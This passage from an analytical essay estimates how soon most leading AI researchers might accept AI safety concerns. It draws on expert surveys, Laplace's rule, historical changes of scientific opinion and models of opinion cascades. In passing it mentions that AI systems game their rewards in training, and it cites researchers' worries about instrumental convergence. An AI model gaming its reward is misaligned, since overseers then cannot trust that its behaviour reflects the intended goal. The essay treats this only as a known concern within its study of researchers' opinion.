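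AI Impacts has not answered Dietterich by name, but in its *FAQ* it responds to the criticism that the survey steers people towards alarm. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and mentioned no risks. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction, even as an example. AI Impacts also points out that the median answer was 5% or 10% in all four versions of the question.

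The agreement among the four versions of the question is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all mention human extinction, though they differ in their time limits and in the causes they mention. If the mention alone leads people to treat extinction as a serious possibility, it will affect the answers to all four. Testing Dietterich's main objection requires a question that doesn't suggest the answer, like the open question in the UCL survey, where very few respondents mentioned existential risk. However, open questions miss views that people hold but don't think to mention. So the open question probably gives a low estimate of how much the subject matters to researchers, and the questions that mention extinction a high one.

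### Who doesn't answer?

If people who dislike a survey's premise decline to take it, as Dietterich did, the remaining sample will be more worried than the field. AI Impacts accepts that this happens but thinks the effect is small. Based on a very small informal poll, it guesses that roughly 10% of non-respondents may be staying away because of their opinions.

An effect of this size would probably be small but not negligible. About 17,800 of those invited in 2024 didn't respond, and a tenth of them would be roughly 9% of everyone invited. If none of these objectors would have given extinction at least a 10% chance, and the other nonrespondents resemble the respondents, the share giving at least 10% falls from 51% to about 46%, and the median probably drops from 10% back to 5%. Many researchers would still take the risk seriously, but fewer than half would put it at 10% or more.

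Other biases push the estimate up or down. AI Impacts thinks safety researchers probably respond more often than others, though there are few of them. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond gave higher probabilities of extinction, so a fully representative sample might be slightly more worried. The UCL survey had a response rate of only 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI in 2023, and AI Impacts found no sign that the UCL team had tried to measure the resulting bias. AI Impacts is judging a rival survey, but a 4% response rate leaves a lot of room for bias in either direction.

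For Shah's question, a more serious gap is that the surveys reach few people at the leading AI companies. The ESPAI report says these researchers are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its sample. Half of Shah's 2,000 are the best-paid industry researchers, and many of them presumably work at these companies.

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading researchers at universities and at companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that such automation would lead to explosive growth. Almost all favoured greater transparency, but they were split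 over whether governments should set "red lines" that AI development must not cross.

The question about red lines is closer to Shah's third test than most survey questions, because it is about whether some things should be off limits. The split suggests that senior researchers can take a danger very seriously and still disagree about a binding rule. However, a researcher can think that nobody should build unsafe superintelligence and still doubt that a legal limit would work. The interviews covered only 25 people, so they can show that some leading researchers hold these positions, but not how many do.

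In 2020 Jacob Pfau lowered his estimate because he thought people in industry were less concerned about safety than academics. The interviews give some reason to doubt this, at least for the leading companies, where researchers seem to find dramatic scenarios more believable. But people who believe AI could soon transform the world also have more reason to work at these companies, and employees there have more to lose by agreeing to wait.

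### An estimate of Shah's fraction

The fraction that Shah wants to forecast is the product of two shares:

P(understands and agrees) = P(understands) × P(agrees, given understanding)

If 60% of top AGI-related researchers understand the concerns and 85% of those agree, then 51% both understand and agree, which just meets the threshold. If 25% understand and 90% of those agree, the result is about 23%, less than half of what is needed. The product can't be larger than either factor, so if fewer than half the researchers understand the concerns, no level of agreement can produce a majority.

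| Share who understand | 60% of them agree | 75% agree | 90% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 15% | 18% |
| 40% | 24% | 30% | 36% |
| 60% | 36% | 45% | 54% |

Field's 21% is the natural starting point for estimating how many researchers understand the concerns, but it needs adjusting. Doubling it, in line with Pfau's assumption about how much prominent researchers read, gives 42%. If 85% of those agree, 36% of researchers both understand and agree. One could equally double the 21% because people may understand an idea without knowing its name. Making both adjustments gives 84% who understand and 71% who also agree. That seems much too high, because the adjustments are guesses, the two groups they add probably overlap, and Shah's test covers more than one concept. Still, the survey can't rule out a majority without some assumption about how well familiarity with a term measures understanding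 of the idea. A range of 20% to 60% seems reasonable.

Agreement among researchers who understand the safety concepts is harder to estimate, because no survey has asked the third test's question. In Field's survey, 78% of the whole sample agreed with a similar but weaker statement. Respondents who were less familiar with the concepts were also less concerned, so the figure among those who know them should be higher, perhaps 85% or 90%. But researchers can be concerned without favoring waiting, so the share who pass the third test could be as low as 60%.

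These ranges give a fraction between 12% and 54%. With 40% understanding and 75% agreeing, which is near the middle, the fraction is 30%. A majority requires both shares to be close to the top of their ranges, so going by the surveys, there probably isn't one yet, although Shah's original 0.1% looks even more overconfident now than it did in 2020. Understanding has more room to grow than agreement. From the middle, universal agreement among those who understand would raise the fraction only to 40%, while raising understanding to 67%, with agreement still at 75%, would raise it to half.

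Researchers at the leading companies could change this estimate. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 best-paid industry researchers do AGI-related work, compared with 400 of the 1,000 most-cited academics, and that only 30% of those academics understand the concerns. If 50% of the company researchers understand them, then 520 of the 1,200 do, and if 85% of those agree with the concerns, 37% of the whole group accepts them. If 80% of the company researchers understand them, the 520 rises to 760 and the 37% to 54%. Company researchers who train large models see reward gaming in their daily work, so 80% is conceivable, but none of the surveys includes enough of them to show which figure is closer to the truth.

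## How often and how fast do scientific communities change their minds?

If the surveys are right and most top researchers don't yet accept the concerns, a forecaster needs to estimate how long a change of that size takes. One approach is to look at how often comparable changes have happened in other fields. That frequency is the base rate, and the set of comparable cases is the reference class. In Ought's 2020 thread, one participant suggested looking at how researchers in other risky new technologies had thought about the risks, and said that a little reading on this had made them slightly more optimistic. Another commenter proposed a calculation that doesn't use other cases.

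### Laplace's rule of succession

To estimate the chance of something that has never happened, Laplace's rule assumes that the event has the same chance every year, and that at the outset every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The average probability of getting through k years without the event is then 1/(k + 1). After n years without it, the probability of m more such years is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so the probability that the event happens within those m years is

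m/(n + m + 1)

The commenter counted from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research plausibly began as a field. By 2020, 64 years had passed without a majority, so the chance of one within the next ten years was 10/75, or 13%.

Shah replied that the reference class is tricky to choose for most outside views. Because the question is about the safety community influencing the AI community, he suggested that one could also count from 2014, when Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which felt to him like the first real attempt to communicate with AI researchers. Only six years had passed since then, which raises the chance to 10/17, or 59%. Shah admitted that he might be neglecting many failed attempts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, although his impression was that it had not tried very hard to engage academics. Its founding in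 2000 gives a third possible starting point.

| Start of the count | Chance within ten years of 2020 | Chance within ten years of 2026, if still unmet | Even odds, counting from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, Dartmouth conference | 13% | 12% | by 2097 |
| 2000, Singularity Institute | 32% | 27% | by 2053 |
| 2014, *Superintelligence* | 59% | 43% | by 2039 |

Under this rule, the median remaining wait is about as long as the wait so far, which explains the last column. Another six years without a majority therefore barely change the median for someone who has already counted 64 years, but double it for someone who started counting in 2014.

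We have to choose the start date ourselves, because it is an input to the rule. The years since 1956 are evidence against a majority only if one could realistically have formed in them. For most of that time hardly anyone was putting the argument to AI researchers, so it makes little sense to count 1975, say, as a failure. But the argument is older than Bostrom's book. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines whose purposes differ from ours, and I. J. Good wrote about keeping an "ultraintelligent machine" under control in 1965. Someone who thinks researchers could have taken these warnings seriously at the time could reasonably start in the 1960s, which gives about 15%.

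The rule also treats a majority as arriving all at once, so it gives the same answer whether 3% or 45% of researchers currently accept the concerns. It therefore ignores useful information, such as a forecaster's estimate that the share is around 30%. As seen from 2020, the rule's probability for 2040 was 24% with the earliest start date in the table and 74% with the latest. Shah's 35% falls within that range, but the range is wide enough to include most sensible forecasts.

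### Four changes of opinion

Historical cases are more informative, although few sciences have dated measurements of what their experts believed. Some dates below are ranges, because surveys came years apart or because the best evidence is a panel's verdict.

| Idea | First serious statement | Majority of experts | Years taken | What tipped opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continents move | 1912 | late 1960s | about 55 | Evidence from the sea floor |
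| An asteroid killed the dinosaurs | 1980 | between 1984 and 2010 | 4 to 30 | An iridium layer, then a crater |
| Humans are warming the climate | 1938 | by 1991 | at most 53 | Measurements of carbon dioxide and temperature, and better models |
| Bacteria cause most peptic ulcers | 1983 | about 1994 | about 11 | Trials in which antibiotics stopped ulcers from returning |

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined. The National Center for Science Education's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* reports that Americans were the most hostile to the theory, partly because few North American geologists worked on the Southern Hemisphere, so it addressed problems they weren't studying. In the 1950s, studies of magnetism in old rocks gave results that made sense if North America and Europe had once formed a single continent. These results persuaded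 the geophysicist Keith Runcorn, but *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* reports that most geologists didn't know the method well enough to appreciate them. The specialists also disagreed among themselves, which gave everyone else a reason to wait.

Data from the ocean floor began to arrive in the mid-1960s. According to the physicist James Trefil, geologists gave up the idea of a fixed Earth in less than five years. When Nitecki and colleagues surveyed geologists in 1977, close to nine in ten accepted plate tectonics. The change took about 55 years counting from Wegener, but under five counting from the decisive data. Laplace's rule has the same ambiguity about the start date. Trefil also points out that the theory geologists accepted was not Wegener's, which had no mechanism for moving the continents and made some false claims. AI researchers might likewise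 come to accept a version of the safety concerns that differs a good deal from the one Shah had in mind in 2020.

The asteroid theory got attention much faster than it got agreement. In 1980, Luis Alvarez and three colleagues reported unusually high levels of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, in rocks from Italy, Denmark and New Zealand that formed around the time the dinosaurs died out. They suggested that an asteroid had thrown up enough dust to stop photosynthesis. The historian William Glen describes the first reception as cool and sceptical, yet researchers from distant disciplines redirected their careers to work on the problem. In 1984, Hoffman and Nitecki surveyed geoscientists in several countries and found opinion divided by nationality and discipline.

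Most vertebrate palaeontologists came to accept that something had hit the Earth but rejected the claim that it had killed the dinosaurs. Geologists identified the crater in Mexico in 1991, and in 2010 a review by 41 scientists concluded that the impact had triggered the extinction. EARTH Magazine's *Do impacts trigger extinctions?* nevertheless describes the struggle over impacts and mass extinctions as ongoing. Similarly, an AI researcher can accept that systems game their rewards and still reject the conclusion that building superintelligent AGI should wait.

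Climate science has the best series of measurements of expert opinion. Svante Arrhenius calculated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, and Guy Callendar argued in 1938 that carbon dioxide from burning fuel was already warming the planet. In 1991, Gallup polled 400 members of two American scientific societies, one for geophysicists and one for meteorologists, and 66% said human-caused warming was under way. In a 2007 survey of the same societies, 84% said so. In Doran and Zimmerman's survey of more than 3,000 earth scientists, published in 2009, 82% thought human activity was a significant cause of warming, as did 75 of the 77 respondents who specialised in climate and published mostly on it.

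Counts of published papers look even more one-sided. Cook and colleagues (2013) examined almost 12,000 abstracts on global climate change and found that about 97% of those that took a position agreed that humans were causing warming. But two-thirds of the abstracts took no position, so the count doesn't directly measure what the researchers believed. A similar count in machine learning would have the same weakness, because most papers on topics like faster training have no reason to mention superintelligence.

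In 1983, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported finding a bacterium in the stomachs of patients with gastritis, and they soon argued that it caused ulcers as well. Many doctors thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria. Trials then showed that ulcers seldom came back once antibiotics had cleared the infection, and in 1994 an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. The panel's recommendation is a good sign of majority opinion among specialists, though it isn't a poll.

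Plate tectonics and ulcers fit Shah's guess that consensus would follow 1 to 10 years after striking evidence. But geologists could measure the sea floor, and doctors could watch an ulcer heal. No experiment on today's AI systems can test a claim about superintelligent ones as directly. Climate change is a closer match because scientists were partly judging a forecast, and a majority took decades to form. Decisive evidence can also take a long time to arrive. *Some thoughts on theoretical physics* estimates that physicists needed more than 40 years, from around 1870, to accept Ludwig Boltzmann's use of probability in the foundations of physics.

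### Scientists on the dangers of their own work

The cases above are about whether a theory is true. Shah's third test is about whether researchers think their own field should hold back, and opinion on that sort of question has sometimes changed much faster.

In 1973, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. That summer, participants at a conference voted to send the US National Academy of Sciences a letter about the possible hazards. In July 1974, a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, and researchers largely complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed, with few dissenters, that most of the work could resume under suitable containment. They also agreed that some experiments were too dangerous to do with the containment then available.

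This is close to what Shah's third test requires, since the scientists named a danger and said that particular work should wait until they could handle it. They went from the first formal warning to near-agreement in under two years. But the organisers chose whom to invite, so the attendees were not a representative sample of the field. The biologists also gave up fairly little by agreeing, because they could expect to resume most experiments within months and already knew how to build containment. By the early 1980s the US authorities had exempted most such experiments from the rules, because experience had made the risks look smaller. A field can therefore accept a concern quickly and later decide that it was exaggerated.

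On 12 July 1945, 25 days before the bombing of Hiroshima, the director of the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago had 150 of its scientists polled on how the United States should use the atomic bomb against Japan. Only 15% chose the militarily most effective use. The largest group, 46%, chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, 26% preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, and the remaining 13% opposed any military use in the war. Because the wording of the second option is ambiguous, the result can be read as 85% wanting something short of immediate full use, or as 61% wanting to use the bomb on Japan in some way.

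The hydrogen bomb is an even clearer case of experts agreeing without changing the outcome. In October 1949, all eight members present at a meeting of the government's scientific advisory committee on atomic energy, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build it. Three months later, President Truman ordered work to go ahead. But eight advisers are too few to represent a whole profession, and other prominent physicists, including Edward Teller, strongly supported the programme.

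Virologists have had longer to reach agreement than the biologists of the 1970s did, but have agreed on less. In 2011, two teams announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, a type of experiment often called gain-of-function research. In January 2012, leading flu researchers declared a 60-day pause, which lasted about a year. In 2014, rival groups of scientists published statements for and against the work. The US government then paused funding for some of it from 2014 to 2017. Virologists knew far more about the danger than most AI researchers knew about instrumental convergence in 2020, so their dispute suggests that understanding a risk doesn't necessarily lead to agreement.

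Laplace's rule can also be used when some past cases have succeeded. After s successes in n cases, the estimated chance that the next will succeed is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If recombinant DNA is the only success among the three technologies, the estimate is 2/5, or 40%. If nuclear weapons also count as a success because of the Chicago poll, it is 3/5, or 60%. Three cases are too few to support either figure, and what counts as a success is debatable.

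### Does the old guard have to die first?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If he was right, the speed of change depends on how quickly older researchers retire or die, and a majority could be decades away even if the arguments are good. Generational change made one participant in the 2020 thread more hopeful, because younger researchers seemed more worried about safety.

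In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's claim on the reception of Darwin's theory. They used what British scientists wrote in the ten years after *On the Origin of Species* was published in 1859 to compare the ages of those who accepted that species evolve with the ages of those who didn't. Later accounts disagree about the result. The medical history journal Hektoen International describes a study of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 in which age had no influence on acceptance, while others cite a gap of about ten years between the average ages of the two groups.

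A ten-year age gap is compatible with a weak effect. If three-quarters of the scientists accepted evolution and their ages had a standard deviation of 14 years, the gap would explain just under 10% of the variation in who accepted it. A scientist's age would have helped a little in guessing his opinion, but many older scientists changed their minds and many younger ones refused to.

Plate tectonics fits less well with Planck's view that older scientists resist new theories. Peter Messeri (1988) found that older geologists adopted the theory sooner than younger ones, and he noted that the earliest followers of the oxygen theory in chemistry had been middle-aged. Younger chemists became more likely than their elders to accept the oxygen theory only once the whole field was well on its way to accepting it. One plausible reason is that established scientists risk less than junior ones by backing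 a controversial idea. Anecdotes from the plate tectonics debate suggest the opposite. For example, the European Geosciences Union quotes a former student in Zürich who remembered a senior professor saying that plate tectonics was interesting but didn't work for the Alps, while younger staff were increasingly convinced.

The best modern evidence comes from the deaths of leading scientists. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used an algorithm that matches papers by topic to define 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked. They then compared how these subfields changed after the death with how 31,142 similar subfields changed whose eminent scientists were still alive, so general trends in science should cancel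 out.

After a star died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the control group, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The increase came from scientists outside the subfield rather than from the star's rivals within it, and within five years these newcomers had fully made up for the collaborators' decline. The increase was largest among the most influential work. Newcomers' papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while those in the bottom quarter didn't rise. The newcomers also relied less on the star's work and on the subfield's existing literature.

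Star scientists seldom kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. Fewer than 1% of them sat on a panel that reviewed grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, and Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to deter outsiders. But their former collaborators in powerful positions could still slow outsiders down.

These results support a narrower claim than Planck's, because they show who publishes in a subfield, not whether living scientists change their minds. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that ordinary research is more vulnerable to a leader's influence than a true revolution, since scientists lose a lot by ignoring a revolutionary discovery. They caution against applying their findings to sciences organised differently. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a paper on the deep learning revolution,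 similarly argues from the literature that the position and influence of established scientists often matter more than age alone. Diverse reports that Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen found early-career biomedical researchers more likely to try newer ideas, but using a new concept in a paper is a smaller step than agreeing that the field should hold back.

Even if young AI researchers are more concerned, replacement by itself is slow. Suppose that 30% of top AGI-related researchers accept the concerns today, that 4% of the group leaves each year at random, and that 60% of the newcomers accept them. If nobody ever changes their mind, the group reaches one half after 27 years. Doubling the turnover to 8% cuts this to 13 years. The best-paid half of Shah's list probably turns over faster than the most-cited half, and AI has grown so quickly that 8% is plausible. For a majority to accept the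 concerns much sooner than this, many existing researchers would have to change their minds, as the geologists did in the 1960s.

### The ideas that never won

All four ideas in the table eventually had broad expert support. Ideas that win get histories, textbooks and surveys of their reception, while most ideas that lose leave little trace, so a list drawn from memory makes success look more common than it is. *The Anna Karenina principle* (2011), a paper on the conditions for success in science, points out that other scientists sometimes note new evidence but don't follow it up. Whether they follow it up depends largely on whether the idea belongs to a discussion already under way and whether they can make sense of it. The paper adds that science has to be conservative, because otherwise it would constantly turn to new paradigms.

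Claims that failed to persuade scientists are easy to find. Two chemists announced in 1989 that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, and most physicists had dismissed the claim within a year. Some geologists argued that the continents had spread apart because the Earth was expanding, but the field accepted plate tectonics instead. Some warnings of danger have also failed to persuade. Critics of large particle colliders argued that the collisions might create a form of matter that would consume the planet, and physicists reviewed the argument and rejected it. In 1942, Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues took this seriously enough to do the calculations, which persuaded them that it wouldn't happen.

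A forecast based only on ideas that succeeded will overestimate the chance of early acceptance. Suppose that of ten serious minority ideas, four are accepted within 20 years, two are accepted after 50 years and four are never accepted. Counting only the six accepted ideas gives a 67% rate of acceptance within 20 years, but the rate for all ten is 40%. Nor can a list of successes be used to estimate the chance of "never", which Shah put at 25% in his prior.

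It can be hard to tell a failed idea from one that is succeeding slowly. A geologist listing failed ideas in 1950 could have included continental drift, which was then 38 years old and had few supporters. A better reference class would start with ideas whose fate was still unknown, such as every minority hypothesis in the review articles of 1980, and follow each of them forward. Until someone assembles one for warnings about new technologies, cases like plate tectonics are more useful for estimating how fast a successful idea spreads than whether an idea will succeed. A forecaster might conclude from them that a successful idea has an even chance of gaining majority acceptance in its field within 20 years. If the same forecaster thinks the safety concerns have a 60% chance of ever gaining majority acceptance, the probability that they gain it within 20 years is 30%.

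## Could researchers' opinion shift suddenly through a preference cascade?

In most of the cases from other sciences, new evidence changed what experts thought. Expressed opinion can also change with hardly any new evidence, if many people already hold a view and begin to admit it. A participant in Ought's 2020 thread thought this could happen among top AGI researchers in the short run and called it a preference cascade, a rapid public shift in which each person who speaks up makes it easier for others to reveal a view they already held. The same commenter suspected that Shah's majority might exist already. If so, the field's public statements were a poor guide to what its researchers believed.

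### Kuran's theory of hidden opinion

The idea of a preference cascade comes from research on revolutions. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) asked why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards surprise nearly everyone at the time. In a September 1977 study, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure. He fled 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

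Kuran distinguishes a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from their public preference, the position they express to others. He calls the gap between the two preference falsification. People who side with the stronger party gain company and protection, while dissenters risk punishment. But hiding one's view compromises one's integrity. Kuran leaves out any benefit from the revolution itself, since one person's voice hardly affects whether it succeeds.

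Let x be a person's private preference, from 0 (fully behind the government) to 1 (fully behind the opposition), and let S be the share of people they expect to side with the opposition. In Kuran's model, they publicly join the opposition when

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F and f are the social rewards for siding with the opposition and with the government, and each grows with the size of that side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. For a given x, the person's threshold is the value of S at which siding with the opposition and siding with the government are equally rewarding. People who strongly favour the opposition have low thresholds and move early, while committed supporters of the government hold out longest.

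In one of Kuran's examples, nobody openly supports the opposition at first. If people come to expect that less than 20% will, its support shrinks back to nothing. If they expect more, it grows until everyone has joined. Kuran then makes private opinion more hostile to the government, so that a fifth of the population wants the opposition's entire programme. Public support stays at zero because nobody expects anyone else to speak. A change in private opinion therefore can't start a cascade without a change in expectations, though it can make enough people privately ready for such a change to start one.

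The theory can also apply in democracies. *Preference Falsification* (Sunstein, 2025) applies it to the elections of Barack Obama and Donald Trump as well as to the French Revolution. Even without a secret police, AI researchers can worry about looking foolish or annoying an employer.

### One person in a hundred

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already shown in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much can depend on the exact mix of thresholds. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1 and will join if one other person is rioting, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

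Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

The general rule is short. If C(r) is the share of people whose threshold is r or lower, and r is the share acting now, then

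share acting in the next round = C(r)

The process stops when C(r) equals r. This happens only at 100% in the original crowd but at 1% in the altered crowd, so participation there never reaches the higher thresholds.

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. About six people in 100 rioted when the standard deviation was just below 12.2, and almost everyone did when it was slightly higher. He also considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large city whose residents' thresholds are evenly spread. About 37% of such crowds contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% contain exactly one such person and nobody willing to be second. More than half of the crowds from the same city therefore produce no more than one rioter, while the rest may produce many.

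For AI researchers, the equivalent threshold is the share of colleagues who would have to voice a concern before they would voice it too. Surveys ask researchers how dangerous AI is, not what their thresholds are. Two researchers who both put the chance of extinction at 10% could have very different thresholds if, for instance, one has tenure and the other has a manager. Granovetter expected teachers with tenure to be more willing to strike than those without it. By the same reasoning, the most-cited academics on Shah's list should on average be more willing to speak than the best-paid company researchers on it.

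Real people don't follow exact thresholds. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulates people who occasionally make mistakes, such as joining too early or dropping out. These mistakes help cascades spread in large groups, where someone will eventually fill a gap in the sequence of thresholds by accident. With Granovetter's average threshold of 25 and standard deviation of 12.2, only about a quarter of cascades reached nearly everyone in groups of 100 when thresholds were exact, but everyone joined within about 25 rounds when the error rate averaged 3%. Groups of 1,000 took about ten rounds, while groups of ten remained unpredictable.

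Shah's 2,000 researchers should therefore be less sensitive to one missing person than the crowd in the square. But Macy and Evtushenko also found that in some groups, with fewer people willing to start, errors only sometimes set off a cascade. A forecaster would have to know which type of group AI researchers are. Also, the simulated people could see how many others had joined, whereas researchers mostly see their own colleagues and whoever is prominent online.

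### Why the date is hard to forecast

Even a forecaster who knew exactly how ready the field was for a cascade, and how likely a triggering event was each year, would face a very wide range of possible dates. If the field were ready and each year had a 10% chance of an event that would start the cascade, there would be a 10% chance of it starting in the first year and a 12% chance of waiting more than 20 years.

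In practice, the forecaster doesn't know whether the field is ready for a cascade. If the probability that it is ready is 30%, the chance of a cascade within five years is about 12%. Five quiet years would be weak evidence against readiness, lowering that 30% only to 20%, because a field that is ready looks much like one that isn't until something happens. In *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, Kuran (1995) expected revolutions to keep surprising people.

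A sudden shift may still be unlikely. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), which tests Kuran's theory in computer simulations, treats political cascades as possible but rare. A forecaster could also explain any quiet period by saying that people are hiding their views, and so should want some evidence of hidden concern before giving a cascade much weight.

### Cascades that change beliefs

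A preference cascade reveals views that people already hold, whereas in an information cascade people adopt a view because others seem to hold it. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described information cascades in 1992.

In a simple model, researchers take turns announcing whether an argument is sound. Each has first reached a private verdict, which has a two-thirds chance of being right. If the first two both say the argument is sound, a third who privately disagrees has two verdicts against one, and sensibly goes along with them. Everyone after that is in the same position, so their announcements add no information. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. The first two are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, so the group eventually settles on the wrong answer one time in five.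 The majority of 100 independent verdicts would almost never be wrong.

An information cascade is also fragile. In the example, one new piece of public evidence as strong as a single researcher's verdict is enough to make people use their own judgement again. The same model can explain why a field would dismiss a concern for years. If the first prominent researchers to comment on AI risk called it science fiction, others could reasonably have copied them without looking into it. A participant in Ought's thread asked how information cascades would work among AI researchers, and how many had read and could remember a list of reward gaming examples. Shah replied only to the participant's other points.

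Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a third mechanism, the availability cascade, in 1999. People judge a danger to be more likely when examples come to mind easily, so each public mention makes the danger seem more plausible and leads to more mentions. Some people also join in to protect their reputations. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?* that the original claim need not be false. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of people repeating a warning is weak evidence of whether it is right.

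Another commenter in the 2020 thread predicted a "belief cascade", which combines several of these mechanisms. The commenter cited office closures early in the COVID-19 pandemic, arguing that the evidence for closing had been available for some time, but offices shut when fear spread and people expected censure for going against the apparent consensus. The commenter thought a demonstration could set off a similar change in AI even if it proved little about the real risks, and gave a very compelling virtual reality experience as a trivial example. The change might then come sooner, more suddenly and for stranger reasons than in Shah's prior. Shah agreed that belief cascades were important but said he had already considered them.

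| Cascade | Why people join | Public statements | Private agreement | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Speaking has become safer | Rise quickly | Barely changes | Barely changes |
| Information | Others seem to know something | Rise | Rises | Rises only if people study the arguments |
| Availability | The danger comes to mind easily, and silence looks bad | Rise quickly | Rises for some | Rises only if people study the arguments |

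### How large a minority is enough?

The best-known experiment on tipping points used a naming game rather than a political or scientific question. Damon Centola and three colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired the members of a group at random and asked both partners to name the person in a picture. They earned money if they gave the same name and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added confederates who always gave the same alternative name.

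Confederates who made up less than about a quarter of a group failed to change the name. When they made up a quarter or more, most of the other members switched. The change was abrupt, as expected from threshold models, and the experimenters had used a mathematical model to predict a tipping point of about 25% before running the experiment.

The 25% threshold from the naming experiment probably doesn't apply to researchers' acceptance of safety concerns. The players had no reason to prefer one name to another except that others used it, and they lost money whenever they failed to match. A researcher deciding whether instrumental convergence is a real problem can disagree with colleagues for years and keep a good job. The confederates also never wavered, whereas many researchers who accept the concerns rarely mention them. The surveys suggest that perhaps 30% of top AGI-related researchers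 already accept the concerns, yet a majority hasn't followed. That estimate may be too high, but it is more likely that the threshold doesn't apply.

Experiments like this are better evidence about conventions within AI research. Whether a paper needs a section on risks, or it is normal to talk about extinction at a conference, depends heavily on what other researchers do. A committed minority could change these conventions quickly without changing many minds about superintelligence.

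### The argument about fire alarms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" in 2017. The essay opens with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two other people, who were working for the experimenters, ignored it.

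Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm matters more for creating common knowledge than as evidence of fire. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so people can leave without looking silly. He thought AGI would have no equivalent signal to let all researchers know that worrying had become respectable, and that many would keep saying AGI was far away until shortly before it arrived.

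The essay challenges the most important step in Shah's forecast, the warning shot that starts the shift. If Yudkowsky is right, even an alarming demonstration could fail to change researchers' minds, because each would see that their colleagues were calm and decide that it wasn't serious.

Katja Grace, who runs the ESPAI surveys, answered Yudkowsky in 2021 in "Beyond fire alarms". She doubted that fear of embarrassment was the main reason groups fail to act, and pointed out that people often ignore real fire alarms. She also thought a field could start to act without one unmistakable event, because reports, incidents and the visible concern of a few respected people can each make it a little easier to react.

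If Yudkowsky is right, researchers' opinion could stay flat through several clear warnings, and it becomes more likely that a majority will never accept safety concerns. If Grace is right, opinion should rise gradually, with no single date that stands out.

The smoke experiment also fits an information cascade better than a preference cascade. Those who stayed in their seats generally said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, not that they had hidden their fear. The calm of the others had apparently affected what they believed. If AI researchers are in the same position, a convincing alarm would change their private views as well as their public statements.

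### Are researchers hiding their concern?

Detecting hidden concern requires comparing what researchers think with what they believe their colleagues think. The NLP Community Metasurvey did this in 2022 for natural language processing, the field that builds language models. Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues asked 480 people for their views on disputed questions and had them guess how many of their colleagues would agree.

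Respondents sometimes badly misjudged what their peers believed. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but on average they guessed that 47% would. The misjudgements that the survey team stressed most were about scaling, benchmarks and linguistics, so they show that researchers can misjudge their peers' opinions, but not that they do so about danger.

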